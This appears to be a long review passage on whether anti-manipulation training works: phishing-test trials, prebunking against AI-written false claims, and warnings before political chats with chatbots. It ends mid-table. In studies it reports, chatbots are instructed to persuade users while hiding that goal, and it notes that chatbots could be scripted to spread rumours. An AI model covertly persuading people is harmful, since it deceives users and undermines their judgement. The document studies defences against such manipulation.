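Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link, opening a harmful file or giving up a password. Many employers train their staff to resist phishing, then test them with fake phishing emails. These tests are the best record we have of how anti-manipulation training affects behavior outside the lesson. Employees usually know that their employer runs such tests, but nobody tells them when one is coming or asks them to look for manipulation. The emails arrive during real work, software logs how people respond, and the tests can go on for months or years.

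The usual method is embedded training, in which an employee who falls for a test email lands on a web page that explains the mistake and gives advice. The theory is that people learn best just after getting something wrong.

### The San Diego trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial in which UC San Diego Health randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups. Each employee received about one test email a month. People in the untrained group who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked got a lesson. It was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and either general or adapted to the email they had just fallen for.

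Trained employees clicked slightly less often. The table shows five of the ten emails, with the four trained groups averaged together.

| Subject of the email | Untrained, clicked | Trained, clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

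The average gap was 1.7 percentage points before rounding, too large to be due to chance in a trial of this size. But the choice of email mattered far more than the training. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

Embedded training reaches few people at a time because only those who click see a lesson. About 10% clicked in a typical test, so the trained groups always included many people who hadn't yet had any embedded training. The 1.7 points measure the effect of the programme as employers run it, and probably understate the effect a lesson would have if everyone read it.

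Most people who reached a lesson didn't read it. Depending on the version, 37% to 51% of visits lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks scripts may account for some of these. More than half ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of lessons. They completed repeat lessons at about the same rate as first ones, so they don't seem to have simply grown tired of the programme.

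The organisation also required every employee to take an online security course each year, which they couldn't just close. Ho and colleagues found that people who had taken it recently clicked on phishing links about as often as people who had taken it many months earlier, with no significant difference between them. Because there was no untrained group, a benefit that never faded would produce the same result. Such a lasting benefit seems unlikely, because in earlier studies people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their starting level within four or five months.

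### Who finishes a lesson

One result from San Diego looks more promising. Among employees shown interactive lessons, those who completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who completed none. But employees chose whether to finish, and those who work through a security exercise during a shift may be more careful to begin with, so requiring everyone to finish might not produce the same reduction.

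Ho and colleagues argue that if completing a lesson were only a sign of a careful person, people who completed the pages of tips should also have clicked less, and they didn't. This is a fair argument, but the interactive exercises took more effort. An employee could complete a page of tips by pressing a button at the bottom, whereas an exercise required an answer to every question. Employees completed 33% of the general tips pages but only 16% of the general exercises, so those who completed the exercises may have been more determined. Ho and colleagues leave open whether completing a lesson was only a sign of a careful person.

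Selection can also make training look harmful. Employees who completed several pages of tips were more likely to click later, but they had to fall for several emails to get those pages. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a click and its lesson from lasting differences between people, using records of 17 test campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Employees who clicked on one test email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked.

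Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Existing differences between people who click and people who don't would explain almost all of the gap in their later click rates at the low estimate, and perhaps a third of it at the high one. Neither estimate is evidence that the average lesson made people safer. Employees who engaged with the lesson page also clicked again more often than those who dismissed it, the reverse of the pattern for San Diego's interactive exercises.

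Repeat clicking was more common when the next email used a similar kind of appeal. Near transfer would have made it less common, because employees had just had a lesson about that kind of email. The design of the page may matter, since repeat clicking largely disappeared after pages that discussed emotions or mental shortcuts, or that urged employees to report suspicious emails, but rose slightly after pages that marked the warning signs on a copy of the email. However, each page accompanied a different test email, so the emails could also explain these differences.

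### A reminder without a lesson

An earlier trial found that embedded training backfired. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company through eight test emails over 15 months. A random half saw a lesson page whenever they fell for one of them. These employees did something dangerous, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the other half.

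In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of respondents who remembered the lesson page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. This may explain the result, since some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. The explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the questionnaire. Warnings on the emails themselves worked much better, cutting dangerous actions by about two-thirds.

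In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) ran a second trial that separated the lesson from the reminder that comes with it. They sent three test emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some employees who fell for one saw a lesson page. Others saw no lesson but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that another failure would mean compulsory training. An untrained group received neither. The table covers people who fell for at least one test email.

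| What happened after a failure | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Email copied to the manager | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The large differences in the last column rest on few people, about ten in the untrained group, one in the lesson group and two in the group whose managers were told. Still, the lesson did no better than an email that taught nothing. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by periodically reminding people that phishing exists. They couldn't test a reminder alone because their email also contained a threat.

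Compulsory training for employees who failed twice didn't clearly help either. Because these employees had no choice, the result is relevant to the San Diego finding about people who completed the exercises. But only about twenty people in the group had to take the training, far too few to detect a modest benefit.

### Why the results disagree

Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, still describe the value of phishing tests as hotly debated. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined 69 studies of security training of all kinds. The average effect on outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes was very large (*d* = 1.02). The effect on behaviour was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so it could be zero. According to *The way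 forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, the behaviour figure comes from studies that compared separate groups of people. Quizzes measure knowledge, so an employer that uses one to check its training will usually see a large improvement even if behaviour has barely changed.

Studies of behaviour also measure different outcomes. In the second trial by Lain and colleagues, the lesson page alone reduced how often people entered their login details but had no clear effect on how often they clicked. Some people click to see where a link leads and then stop. The San Diego trial counted only clicks, so it may have missed part of the benefit.

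Lain and colleagues suggest that delay matters too, because a reminder wears off. Their second trial found an improvement with emails about every two weeks. The San Diego trial found a small improvement with one email a month, and the 15-month trial found none with one about every two months. These results fit the suggestion, but the three trials differ in too many other ways to establish it. Forgetting also doesn't explain why trained employees did worse than untrained ones.

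The difficulty of the test emails can affect click rates much more than training does. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) report a trial at a financial technology firm that trained employees before the test instead of after they made a mistake. About 6,000 employees watched videos, another 6,000 watched the videos and did exercises, and 462 had no training. Everyone then got one test email within three months. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained. Click rates ranged from 7% for emails that security staff had rated easy to spot to 15% for those rated hard.

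The title of that paper slightly overstates its evidence. With only 462 untrained people, the 95% confidence interval runs from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower after training to one 3.5 points higher. The study could therefore have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

Simple before-and-after figures can mislead because the difficulty of the test emails affects how many employees fall for them. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* reports data from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training. The share of employees likely to fall for an attack falls from around a third to 19% after three months of training, and the article puts the possible reduction at 80%. Easier test emails could produce a similar drop even if employees learned nothing. KnowBe4 also supplied the annual course in San Diego, where recent training made no detectable difference.

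All of these trials judged employees by how they handled fake emails. None shows whether trained employees also ignored genuine emails more often, so even a clear drop in clicks could partly reflect scepticism towards all emails.

### Knowing the rules and clicking anyway

After their second trial, Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had fallen for at least two of the three emails. Almost none had gone through the lesson page. Some had been too busy, and others closed it as soon as they realised the email was a test. The few who read it said they already knew the material. One of them could list the "golden rules" for spotting a phishing email but had fallen for all three emails.

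The interviewees described a problem of attention. They had many emails to get through and weren't thinking about phishing when they clicked. They were volunteers, so they may not be typical, but their accounts match the meta-analysis, in which training improved knowledge much more than behaviour. Like the students who remembered the general's story but didn't use it on the tumour puzzle, they had the knowledge but nothing prompted them to apply it.

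The same could happen to a chatbot user who is busy comparing insurance premiums. A course could teach that person to define every sales tactic without making them more likely to notice one during the conversation.

Employers can at least use defences that don't depend on everyone's attention. Ho and colleagues recommend password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct website. Employees can also protect each other by reporting suspicious emails. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports of a test email arrived within five minutes, fast enough for a security team to protect people who hadn't opened it yet. People talking privately with a chatbot don't have colleagues who might warn them.

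### Emails written by AI

Phishing training often teaches people to look for visible flaws such as spelling mistakes and odd formatting, but AI-written emails can lack these flaws. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a small study with 101 participants, found that 54% clicked on links in AI-written emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts. In comparison, 12% clicked on links in ordinary scam emails.

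Some familiarity with phishing doesn't seem to protect people enough. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had moderate knowledge of it, yet they found AI-written emails realistic and less suspicious than a comparison set of phishing emails. The study didn't train anyone, so we can't tell whether people with less knowledge would have done worse.

There is little direct evidence on training. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) mentions another study in which people who had fallen for phishing before were two to three times more susceptible to AI-written emails, even after awareness training. This is consistent with the lasting differences between people that Hydari and colleagues describe, but it doesn't show what effect the training had. Measuring that effect would require a trial like San Diego's, with AI-written emails and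 an untrained group.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing emails written by AI, recommends teaching employees that personal details don't prove a message is genuine, and focusing training on verifying and reporting messages. Some participants became suspicious because a real request would have come by phone or through an internal website. A rule such as "confirm any unexpected request through another channel" works however well the email is written, because employees don't have to find a flaw in the text. They still have to remember the rule when the email arrives.

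## Prebunking tested on AI-written claims and delivered by chatbots

A false claim written by AI may contain no spelling mistakes, but it still has to give people a reason to believe it, such as an expert's name, a frightening prospect or a hint of a cover-up. In theory, prebunking lessons about these techniques should work whether a person or an AI wrote the claim. AI can also write these lessons or teach them in conversation.

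### Techniques drawn from fact-checks

Most prebunking games and videos teach a handful of techniques chosen by their designers. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, instead looked for techniques in 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had examined. They used the language model GPT-4o to list up to five persuasive tactics in each claim, which produced about 28,000 different descriptions. Two of the researchers merged these into 48 strategies in 13 broader groups. Six groups are forms of social influence, such as appeals to authority or to what everyone else is doing. Three are hiding information, distorting it and making it up. The last four are emotional appeals in general, appeals to fear, vivid imagery and conspiracy theories.

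Appeals to authority and emotional appeals each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories often came with made-up information and appeals to fear. This pattern held in all 15 languages with enough claims to check.

These figures don't show whether false claims use persuasive techniques more often than true ones, because fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the collection true. A doctor giving sound advice also appeals to authority. Someone who treated every technique on the list as a warning sign might reject a lot of accurate information. Guo and colleagues therefore wrote a short reminder that a persuasive technique shows how someone is presenting a claim, not that the claim is false.

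### Five briefings

In July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. The first got no briefing, the second got only the reminder, and the third got an accuracy prompt. The fourth learned about the 13 groups of strategies and practised spotting them in three claims, with feedback. The fifth got the "full briefing", which was the same lesson followed by the reminder.

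Everyone then rated 20 claims for believability, from 1 to 7. The researchers had compiled seven true claims from news outlets and official sources, and GPT-4o had written the other 13, which were false. The claims covered subjects such as the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. The main measure of discernment was the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. The last column of the table gives the same gap for a language model simulating survey respondents.

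| Briefing | People, true claims | People, false claims | People, gap | GPT-4o-mini, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 0.77 |
| Reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Strategies only | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 | 1.61 |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 2.06 |

The full briefing widened people's gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.58; *p* = .39 after correction for multiple tests). With about 150 people per group, the experiment would usually have missed a real effect of that size, so this result doesn't rule out a small average benefit.

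Results on a second measure looked slightly better. The chance that a person would rate a random true claim above a random false one rose from 76% to 80% (*p* = .047). But the researchers had excluded three people who entered through a leaked survey link, and including them raises the *p*-value to .20. The exclusion was reasonable, but the result is weak because it depends on three people out of 752.

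Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, which is encouraging given the dispute over whether prebunking games mostly teach scepticism. However, the true claims were plain statements of fact, such as the dates of the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, and gave a suspicious reader very little to object to. To find out whether the briefing makes people cynical, researchers would also need to test true claims that use fear, authority or vivid imagery.

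The false claims also made the test easier. Guo and colleagues had given GPT-4o some version of their list of strategies when generating roughly four-fifths of these claims. The techniques in the lesson were therefore an unusually good guide to which claims were false, but people still improved only a little.

For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people need the reminder. Learning the strategies without it didn't lower belief in true claims, and adding it made no clear difference. The reminder might have mattered more if the true claims had been written in a more persuasive style.

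### The gain on unfamiliar claims

After judging each claim, people rated how familiar they had been with its topic. The full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims about unfamiliar topics and by 0.04 points (−0.43 to 0.50) on claims about familiar ones. A plausible explanation is that people who know the facts can judge a claim directly, while others have to rely more on how it is presented.

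Guo and colleagues preregistered this comparison as a secondary test, so the result is more credible than, for example, their exploratory finding that the briefing seemed to help Republicans more than Democrats.

A preregistered secondary result is still weaker evidence than a successful main test. The researchers corrected for multiple testing only across their three main tests, and each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. Their plan also allowed for a difference in either direction, so a larger gain on familiar claims would have counted as a finding too. The test for any variation in the five briefings' effects with familiarity gave a very low *p*-value (.0004), but that doesn't justify the same confidence in the 0.42 estimate, whose interval almost reaches zero.

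Another problem is that people rated their familiarity with the topics after the briefing, which might have changed which topics they called unfamiliar. Average familiarity was similar in all five groups, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. More people also dropped out of the two groups that learned the strategies (15%, compared with 8% in the others), and those who stayed may have been more patient. The natural next step would be an experiment that measures familiarity before the briefing and makes unfamiliar claims the main test.

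Even a few minutes after the full briefing, people rarely named the strategies they had been taught unless asked. Of their explanations for their ratings of false claims, 4.1% named one, compared with 1.3% among people who had no briefing. They may have noticed more techniques than they wrote down.

### Why simulated people improved more

Guo and colleagues first tried the briefings on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller language model. They told it to answer as 50 different Americans, using profiles built from real people's answers to more than 500 survey questions. The full briefing raised the model's discernment gap from 0.77 to 2.06, a gain more than five times as large as people's. It also raised the simulated belief in true claims, while real people's belief in them didn't change.

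The comparison was unequal because many of the human participants had lived through and read about the events in the claims, which happened after the model's training data ended. Without any briefing, people separated true claims from false ones about as well as the model did after the full briefing.

The researchers also, in effect, cued the model but not the people to use the briefing. The model received the briefing again with every claim and had to name the strategies it detected before giving a rating. People read the briefing once and then had to remember to use it, the step where most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed.

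The same model produced the answers for all 50 profiles, so they can't be treated as 50 independent people. The tiny *p*-values show that GPT-4o-mini responds consistently to the briefing, but they don't measure how much human readers would vary.

Simulations like this have a mixed record. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), models given the same survey data predict individual answers fairly well but reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects researchers have checked. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that language models often show larger effects than people do, and significant effects where the original human studies found none. The playbook experiment fits that description. On misinformation, *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) found that simulated respondents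 exaggerate the link between believing a claim and sharing it.

Simulations might still help researchers choose which lesson to test on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses proposals to use them to rank interventions without relying on the simulated effect sizes, but warns that the rankings will be coarser than they look. Here, the full briefing ranked first with both people and GPT-4o-mini, while the accuracy prompt ranked second with people and tied for last with the model. The differences between interventions in the human results could all be due to chance.

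The best argument for the reminder comes from a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored on claims about which it reported having no factual knowledge. Teaching it the strategies without the reminder cut the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 to 0.44, because it rated true claims lower and false ones the same. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96. This result matters for anyone using a model to screen posts. It also suggests a risk to look for in people, but it isn't evidence that people react the same way.

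### Election rumours, by article or chatbot

AI can also deliver the prebunking. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 presidential election. Participants either read articles written by GPT-4o or discussed the same material with a chatbot. The material refuted false rumours on one of two topics: non-citizens swinging elections, or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. A comparison group got neutral AI-written material on subjects such as planning when to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that promoted the rumours on their topic.

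Prebunking lowered agreement with these rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the neutral material. After reading the false articles, the comparison group moved 0.19 points towards the rumours, while the prebunked group moved 0.13 points away from them. One to three weeks later, after the election, the effect was 0.20 points among the 4,385 people who answered again. Prebunking also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points at first. By the second survey, that effect was too small to distinguish from zero, because learning who had won had changed confidence among both parties' supporters by much more.

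Average agreement was already 4.7 before the lesson, so many participants had probably heard the rumours. For them, the lesson was partly an ordinary correction.

The benefit also reached rumours that the lesson hadn't covered. People who had learned about non-citizen voting, for instance, became less likely to believe rumours about voter rolls. Across both lessons, agreement with rumours on the untaught topic fell by 0.48 points immediately and was still 0.44 points lower after the election. This is some of the best evidence of transfer from AI-delivered prebunking, but the two topics are similar, since both concern ineligible people supposedly voting, and the chatbot could also draw on general facts about election security. Participants read no articles promoting the untaught topic's rumours, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would resist someone arguing for them.

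Linegar and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the articles. In a simple analysis, the chatbot lowered belief in the targeted rumours by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.66 for the articles. The difference could be due to chance, partly because the article groups had only 624 people. But the study gives no evidence that a conversation works better than an article, which is much cheaper to provide.

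One reason may be that 31% of the people assigned to a chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. Excluding people who barely engaged with the chatbot or the articles raised the overall immediate effect from 0.32 to 0.46 points. But the people who engaged may have differed from the others to begin with, as may the employees who chose to finish the phishing lessons.

### Practising an argument

The election chatbot mostly presented refutations. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built MindFort, a system whose chatbot makes users produce their own. It states a misconception, such as that daily brushing harms tooth enamel, and asks the user to disprove it. If the user simply disagrees, it asks for evidence or a better argument. McGuire thought people needed this kind of practice in defending their beliefs, and the practice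 might also counter the tendency Tomaino found for people to argue back less with an AI.

The researchers recruited 65 people and analysed results from 61. Each person took four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. In one lesson they argued with the chatbot, in another they read an essay supporting the true belief, in a third they wrote refutations of four misconceptions, and in the remaining one they had no training. Every lesson ended with a persuasive false essay, and people rated their certainty in the true belief on a 15-point scale before and after reading it.

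| Training | Average fall in certainty after the false essay |
|---|---|
| None | 2.18 |
| Reading | 1.80 |
| Writing | 1.62 |
| Arguing with the chatbot | 0.50 |

The chatbot did significantly better than no training (*p* = .001), but its advantage over reading and writing could be due to chance. To adjust for how easily each person was persuaded, Szabó and colleagues then compared every score with that person's fall in certainty without training. After this adjustment, the chatbot was significantly better than both.

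But the adjustment shouldn't change that comparison. Suppose someone's certainty fell by 3 points without training, 2 after reading and 1 after the chatbot. The chatbot's advantage over reading is 1 point whether or not we first subtract each score from 3. The new result therefore probably comes from another step in the analysis, such as which extreme scores the researchers removed.

Another analysis accounted for differences between topics as well as people. It found no clear benefit from any of the training, including the chatbot, whose estimated advantage over no training was only 0.32 points. The false essays on exercise and binge drinking weakened people's beliefs much more than the one on dental hygiene. MindFort is a promising idea, but it needs a larger trial.

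The experiment didn't test whether any benefit lasts or carries over to other misconceptions. People read the false essay straight after the training, and the essay used the same four misconceptions they had just practised refuting. The chatbot's approach also carries some risk, because it has to argue for false beliefs. One participant said afterwards that they "did lose a little confidence in my belief".

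### From a written claim to a conversation

Like most earlier prebunking research, all three experiments used a written text that couldn't respond as the final test. A conversation can mix helpful messages with manipulative ones, as *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out, and it is also more persuasive. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52% for the later GPT-4.5. A lesson that works well on written claims could therefore be too weak against a chatbot.

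Chatbots that teach resistance also pose a risk, because they are persuasive themselves. The election chatbot lowered belief in false rumours because the researchers wrote its script and supplied it with accurate material. Someone else could use the same design to spread the rumours. The AI in Costello and colleagues' experiments could likewise argue for a conspiracy theory as well as against one. The list of strategies can also be misused. When Guo and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o, simulated readers found the model's false claims more believable, with average ratings rising from 2.68 to as much as 2.94 out of 7. For this reason, the researchers share the strategy briefings only on request.

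Users can't easily tell from a conversation who wrote the script a chatbot is following. MindFort's method offers some protection because it has people look for evidence outside the conversation. When one participant asked for sources, the chatbot told them to search for studies themselves.

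## Warnings before a political conversation with a chatbot

Users normally can't see a chatbot's instructions, which may include an order to persuade them without admitting it. Perhaps the simplest defence is to warn people about such orders just before the conversation. Two research teams tested this in political conversations in 2026, and both found that an on-screen warning cut the chatbot's influence by roughly half. A label identifying the chatbot as an AI, which European law now requires, had no meaningful effect.

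### Persuasion knowledge and forewarning

In 1994, the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright used the term persuasion knowledge for people's understanding that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. A shopper who realises that a salesman's compliments are part of a sales pitch takes them differently from one who thinks he is just being friendly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) that a notice should make people resist if it reveals a persuasive purpose they hadn't recognised, but add little if the purpose is already obvious.

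Psychologists have tested advance warnings since the 1960s. Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) combined 17 experiments in which people met an argument against their own view, and some were warned first. The warned people moved about 0.4 standard deviations less towards the argument. This effect is larger than the effect of any of the prebunking videos on what people trusted.

There are two main explanations for this resistance. People may dislike being pushed and resist regardless of the subject, a reaction psychologists call reactance. Or the warning may prompt them to think of objections. In experiments by Petty and Cacioppo (1977), people who knew the subject and position of a coming message thought of arguments against it while they waited. Wood and Quinn estimated the resistance in two of these experiments at about 0.75 standard deviations.

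Studies of distraction also suggest that people need time to think. In three of the experiments Wood and Quinn reviewed, people who had been warned strongly resisted the argument, but those who had to do an unrelated task between the warning and the argument showed no resistance. These experiments were small, and others that also added a delay had mixed results. Still, someone who dismisses a warning and goes straight back to comparing pensions is much like the people who were distracted.

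In five of six experiments that varied how much an issue affected people personally, people resisted more when it affected them more. A survey participant discussing a randomly chosen policy has little at stake. A warning might therefore work better before a conversation about the person's own money or health, though nobody has shown this for chatbots.

Wood and Quinn also found that after a warning but before the argument, people tended to move towards the position they were about to hear, especially if they expected an expert. Wood and Quinn think people did this to avoid feeling gullible, since someone who already partly agrees has less of their opinion left to change. The shift doesn't seem to last once people hear the argument. But it suggests that warned people care about how easily influenced they appear, which could also affect how they answer a survey after talking to a chatbot.

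### A four-sentence warning

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a four-sentence warning before the conversation. They read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate. The last sentence covered selective evidence, noting that a model may emphasise one side of an issue. This is a better description of chatbot persuasion than most lessons on propaganda give.

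In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Orchinik and Rand measured persuasion with five questions, which covered opinions and included one asking people to direct a $100 donation either to a group fighting gentrification or to one promoting zoning reform. On a 100-point scale, warned people were 1.81 points less persuaded than unwarned people (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

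In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked to xAI's model Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. The same general warning reduced the shift in opinion by 3.23 points, though the interval just included zero (−0.04 to 6.51). Another group also learned which side the AI was instructed to argue for. Their opinions shifted 3.50 points less than those of unwarned people (0.06 to 6.93), so the extra detail made no clear difference. With roughly 400 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

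Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). General trust in generative AI fell by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

### Why two points out of eight can be a half

In the same analysis, warnings reduced opinion change by a pooled 2.06 points, while opinions in the unwarned groups moved by an average of 8.42 points. Dividing the first number by the second gives a reduction of 24%, half the headline figure.

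Both calculations are correct, but they average in a different order. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each of 32 comparisons, one for every combination of warning and topic or persuasion style, and then pooled the percentages. The result can differ from a percentage calculated from two averages.

Suppose an AI shifts people's views by 4 points in a large experiment and by 12 points in a small one, and a warning halves the shift in both, removing 2 points and 6 points. When researchers pool these reductions, they give more weight to the more precise experiment. If the large experiment gets nine-tenths of the weight, the pooled reduction is 2.4 points. But if the two experiments count equally towards the average unwarned shift, that average is 8 points, so the pooled reduction is only 30% of it rather than half.

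Something similar probably happened here. The first experiment's estimate was about three times as precise as the second's, and the pooled estimate of 2.06 points is close to the first experiment's 1.81. The average shift among unwarned participants is also extremely uncertain, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34, so dividing by it gives an unreliable ratio.

The 48.1% figure also has weaknesses. The second experiment had only about 27 people per topic in each group, and a percentage is very unstable when its denominator is small and noisy. It is safer to say that the warning reduced the shift by about two or three points.

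The 8.42-point shift among unwarned participants isn't a clean measure of persuasion either. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one next time, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who rated a policy at 90 might rate it at 86 half an hour later without having talked to anyone. This drift would look like persuasion because the AI argued against each person's starting view, except near the middle of the scale, where its side was random. The study had no group with an unrelated conversation to show how large the drift was.

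The drift should affect warned and unwarned people equally, so the comparison between them is still valid. But it might make the warning look less effective than it is. If 2 of 8 points are drift, only 6 are persuasion, so a warning that removes 3 points has removed half of the persuasion rather than the three-eighths it appears to have removed.

### An AI label and a statement of intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested two kinds of notice on 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026. Each person discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in what the researchers described as campaign outreach. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

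One group received no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. A third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure, which described what the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them of and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. The last two groups had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner with a shorter version remained on the screen throughout the chat.

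| Notice | People | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 |

After adjustment for people's starting views, the label made a difference of 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat differences below 3.7 points as negligible, and the whole interval falls well within that limit. This is evidence that any effect was negligible, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect.

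Disclosing the chatbot's intent reduced persuasion by about 6.8 points compared with either of the other groups. The claim that a warning halves persuasion is better supported here than in the American experiments, because the chatbot argued for its assigned policy whatever the person thought of it, and starting views averaged close to 50. Drift towards the middle therefore shouldn't have inflated the shift much.

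People who saw the intent disclosure were more aware afterwards that the chatbot had tried to persuade them. They also reported more counterarguing, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their chat messages gave some support to this, as 15.5% of them used an explicit phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of people who saw no notice and 7.5% of those who saw only the label. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, so a notice that prompts them to argue is useful. But the survey asked about counterarguing after it asked about opinions, and people who hadn't changed their minds may simply have remembered more objections.

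### Labels that change nothing

The AI label probably failed in this experiment because people could tell they were talking to a chatbot without it. In every group, at least 98% knew they had talked to one, and almost 30% of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also fail to reduce persuasion when readers learn something new from them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers labeled the message as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. Only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the unlabeled message, compared with nearly everyone who saw the AI label.

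The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and labeling them as AI changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (−1.73 to 1.96). Older readers responded less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label. The researchers also called the AI an expert, which might have offset some distrust.

Some earlier experiments seem to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the researchers attributed them to an AI. But readers may rate an argument lower because they think an AI wrote it and still change their opinion after reading it.

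Warnings about personal targeting have done little better. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) examined microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to personal characteristics. Participants saw real political adverts from Facebook, some of which suited their level of openness to new experiences. Some of the matching adverts came with a pop-up saying that the style seemed tailored to appeal to them.

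Across three studies with 432 to 669 participants each, people rated the matching adverts as more persuasive than the others by 0.15 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale. The pop-up lowered those ratings by only 0.03 to 0.06 points. Carrella and colleagues conclude that it had practically no effect, but their test counted effects of up to 0.126 points as none, which is more than half of the matching adverts' advantage. In the last study, the pop-up may have removed about a third of that advantage. Overall, the pop-up probably left most of a small advantage in place.

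Carrella and colleagues suggest that people may also have taken the pop-up as a recommendation, confirming that the advert suited them. Participants knew, too, that the personality data came from surveys they had filled in themselves, which is less alarming than secret tracking.

People can learn to recognise this kind of targeting. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) reports that filling in a short questionnaire about their own personality made people up to 26 percentage points better at identifying adverts aimed at them. But the experiments tested only recognition, and even when the pop-up identified targeted adverts for people, the adverts kept most of their extra appeal.

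The table compares what people could learn from each notice with its effect.

| Notice | What people could learn from it | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
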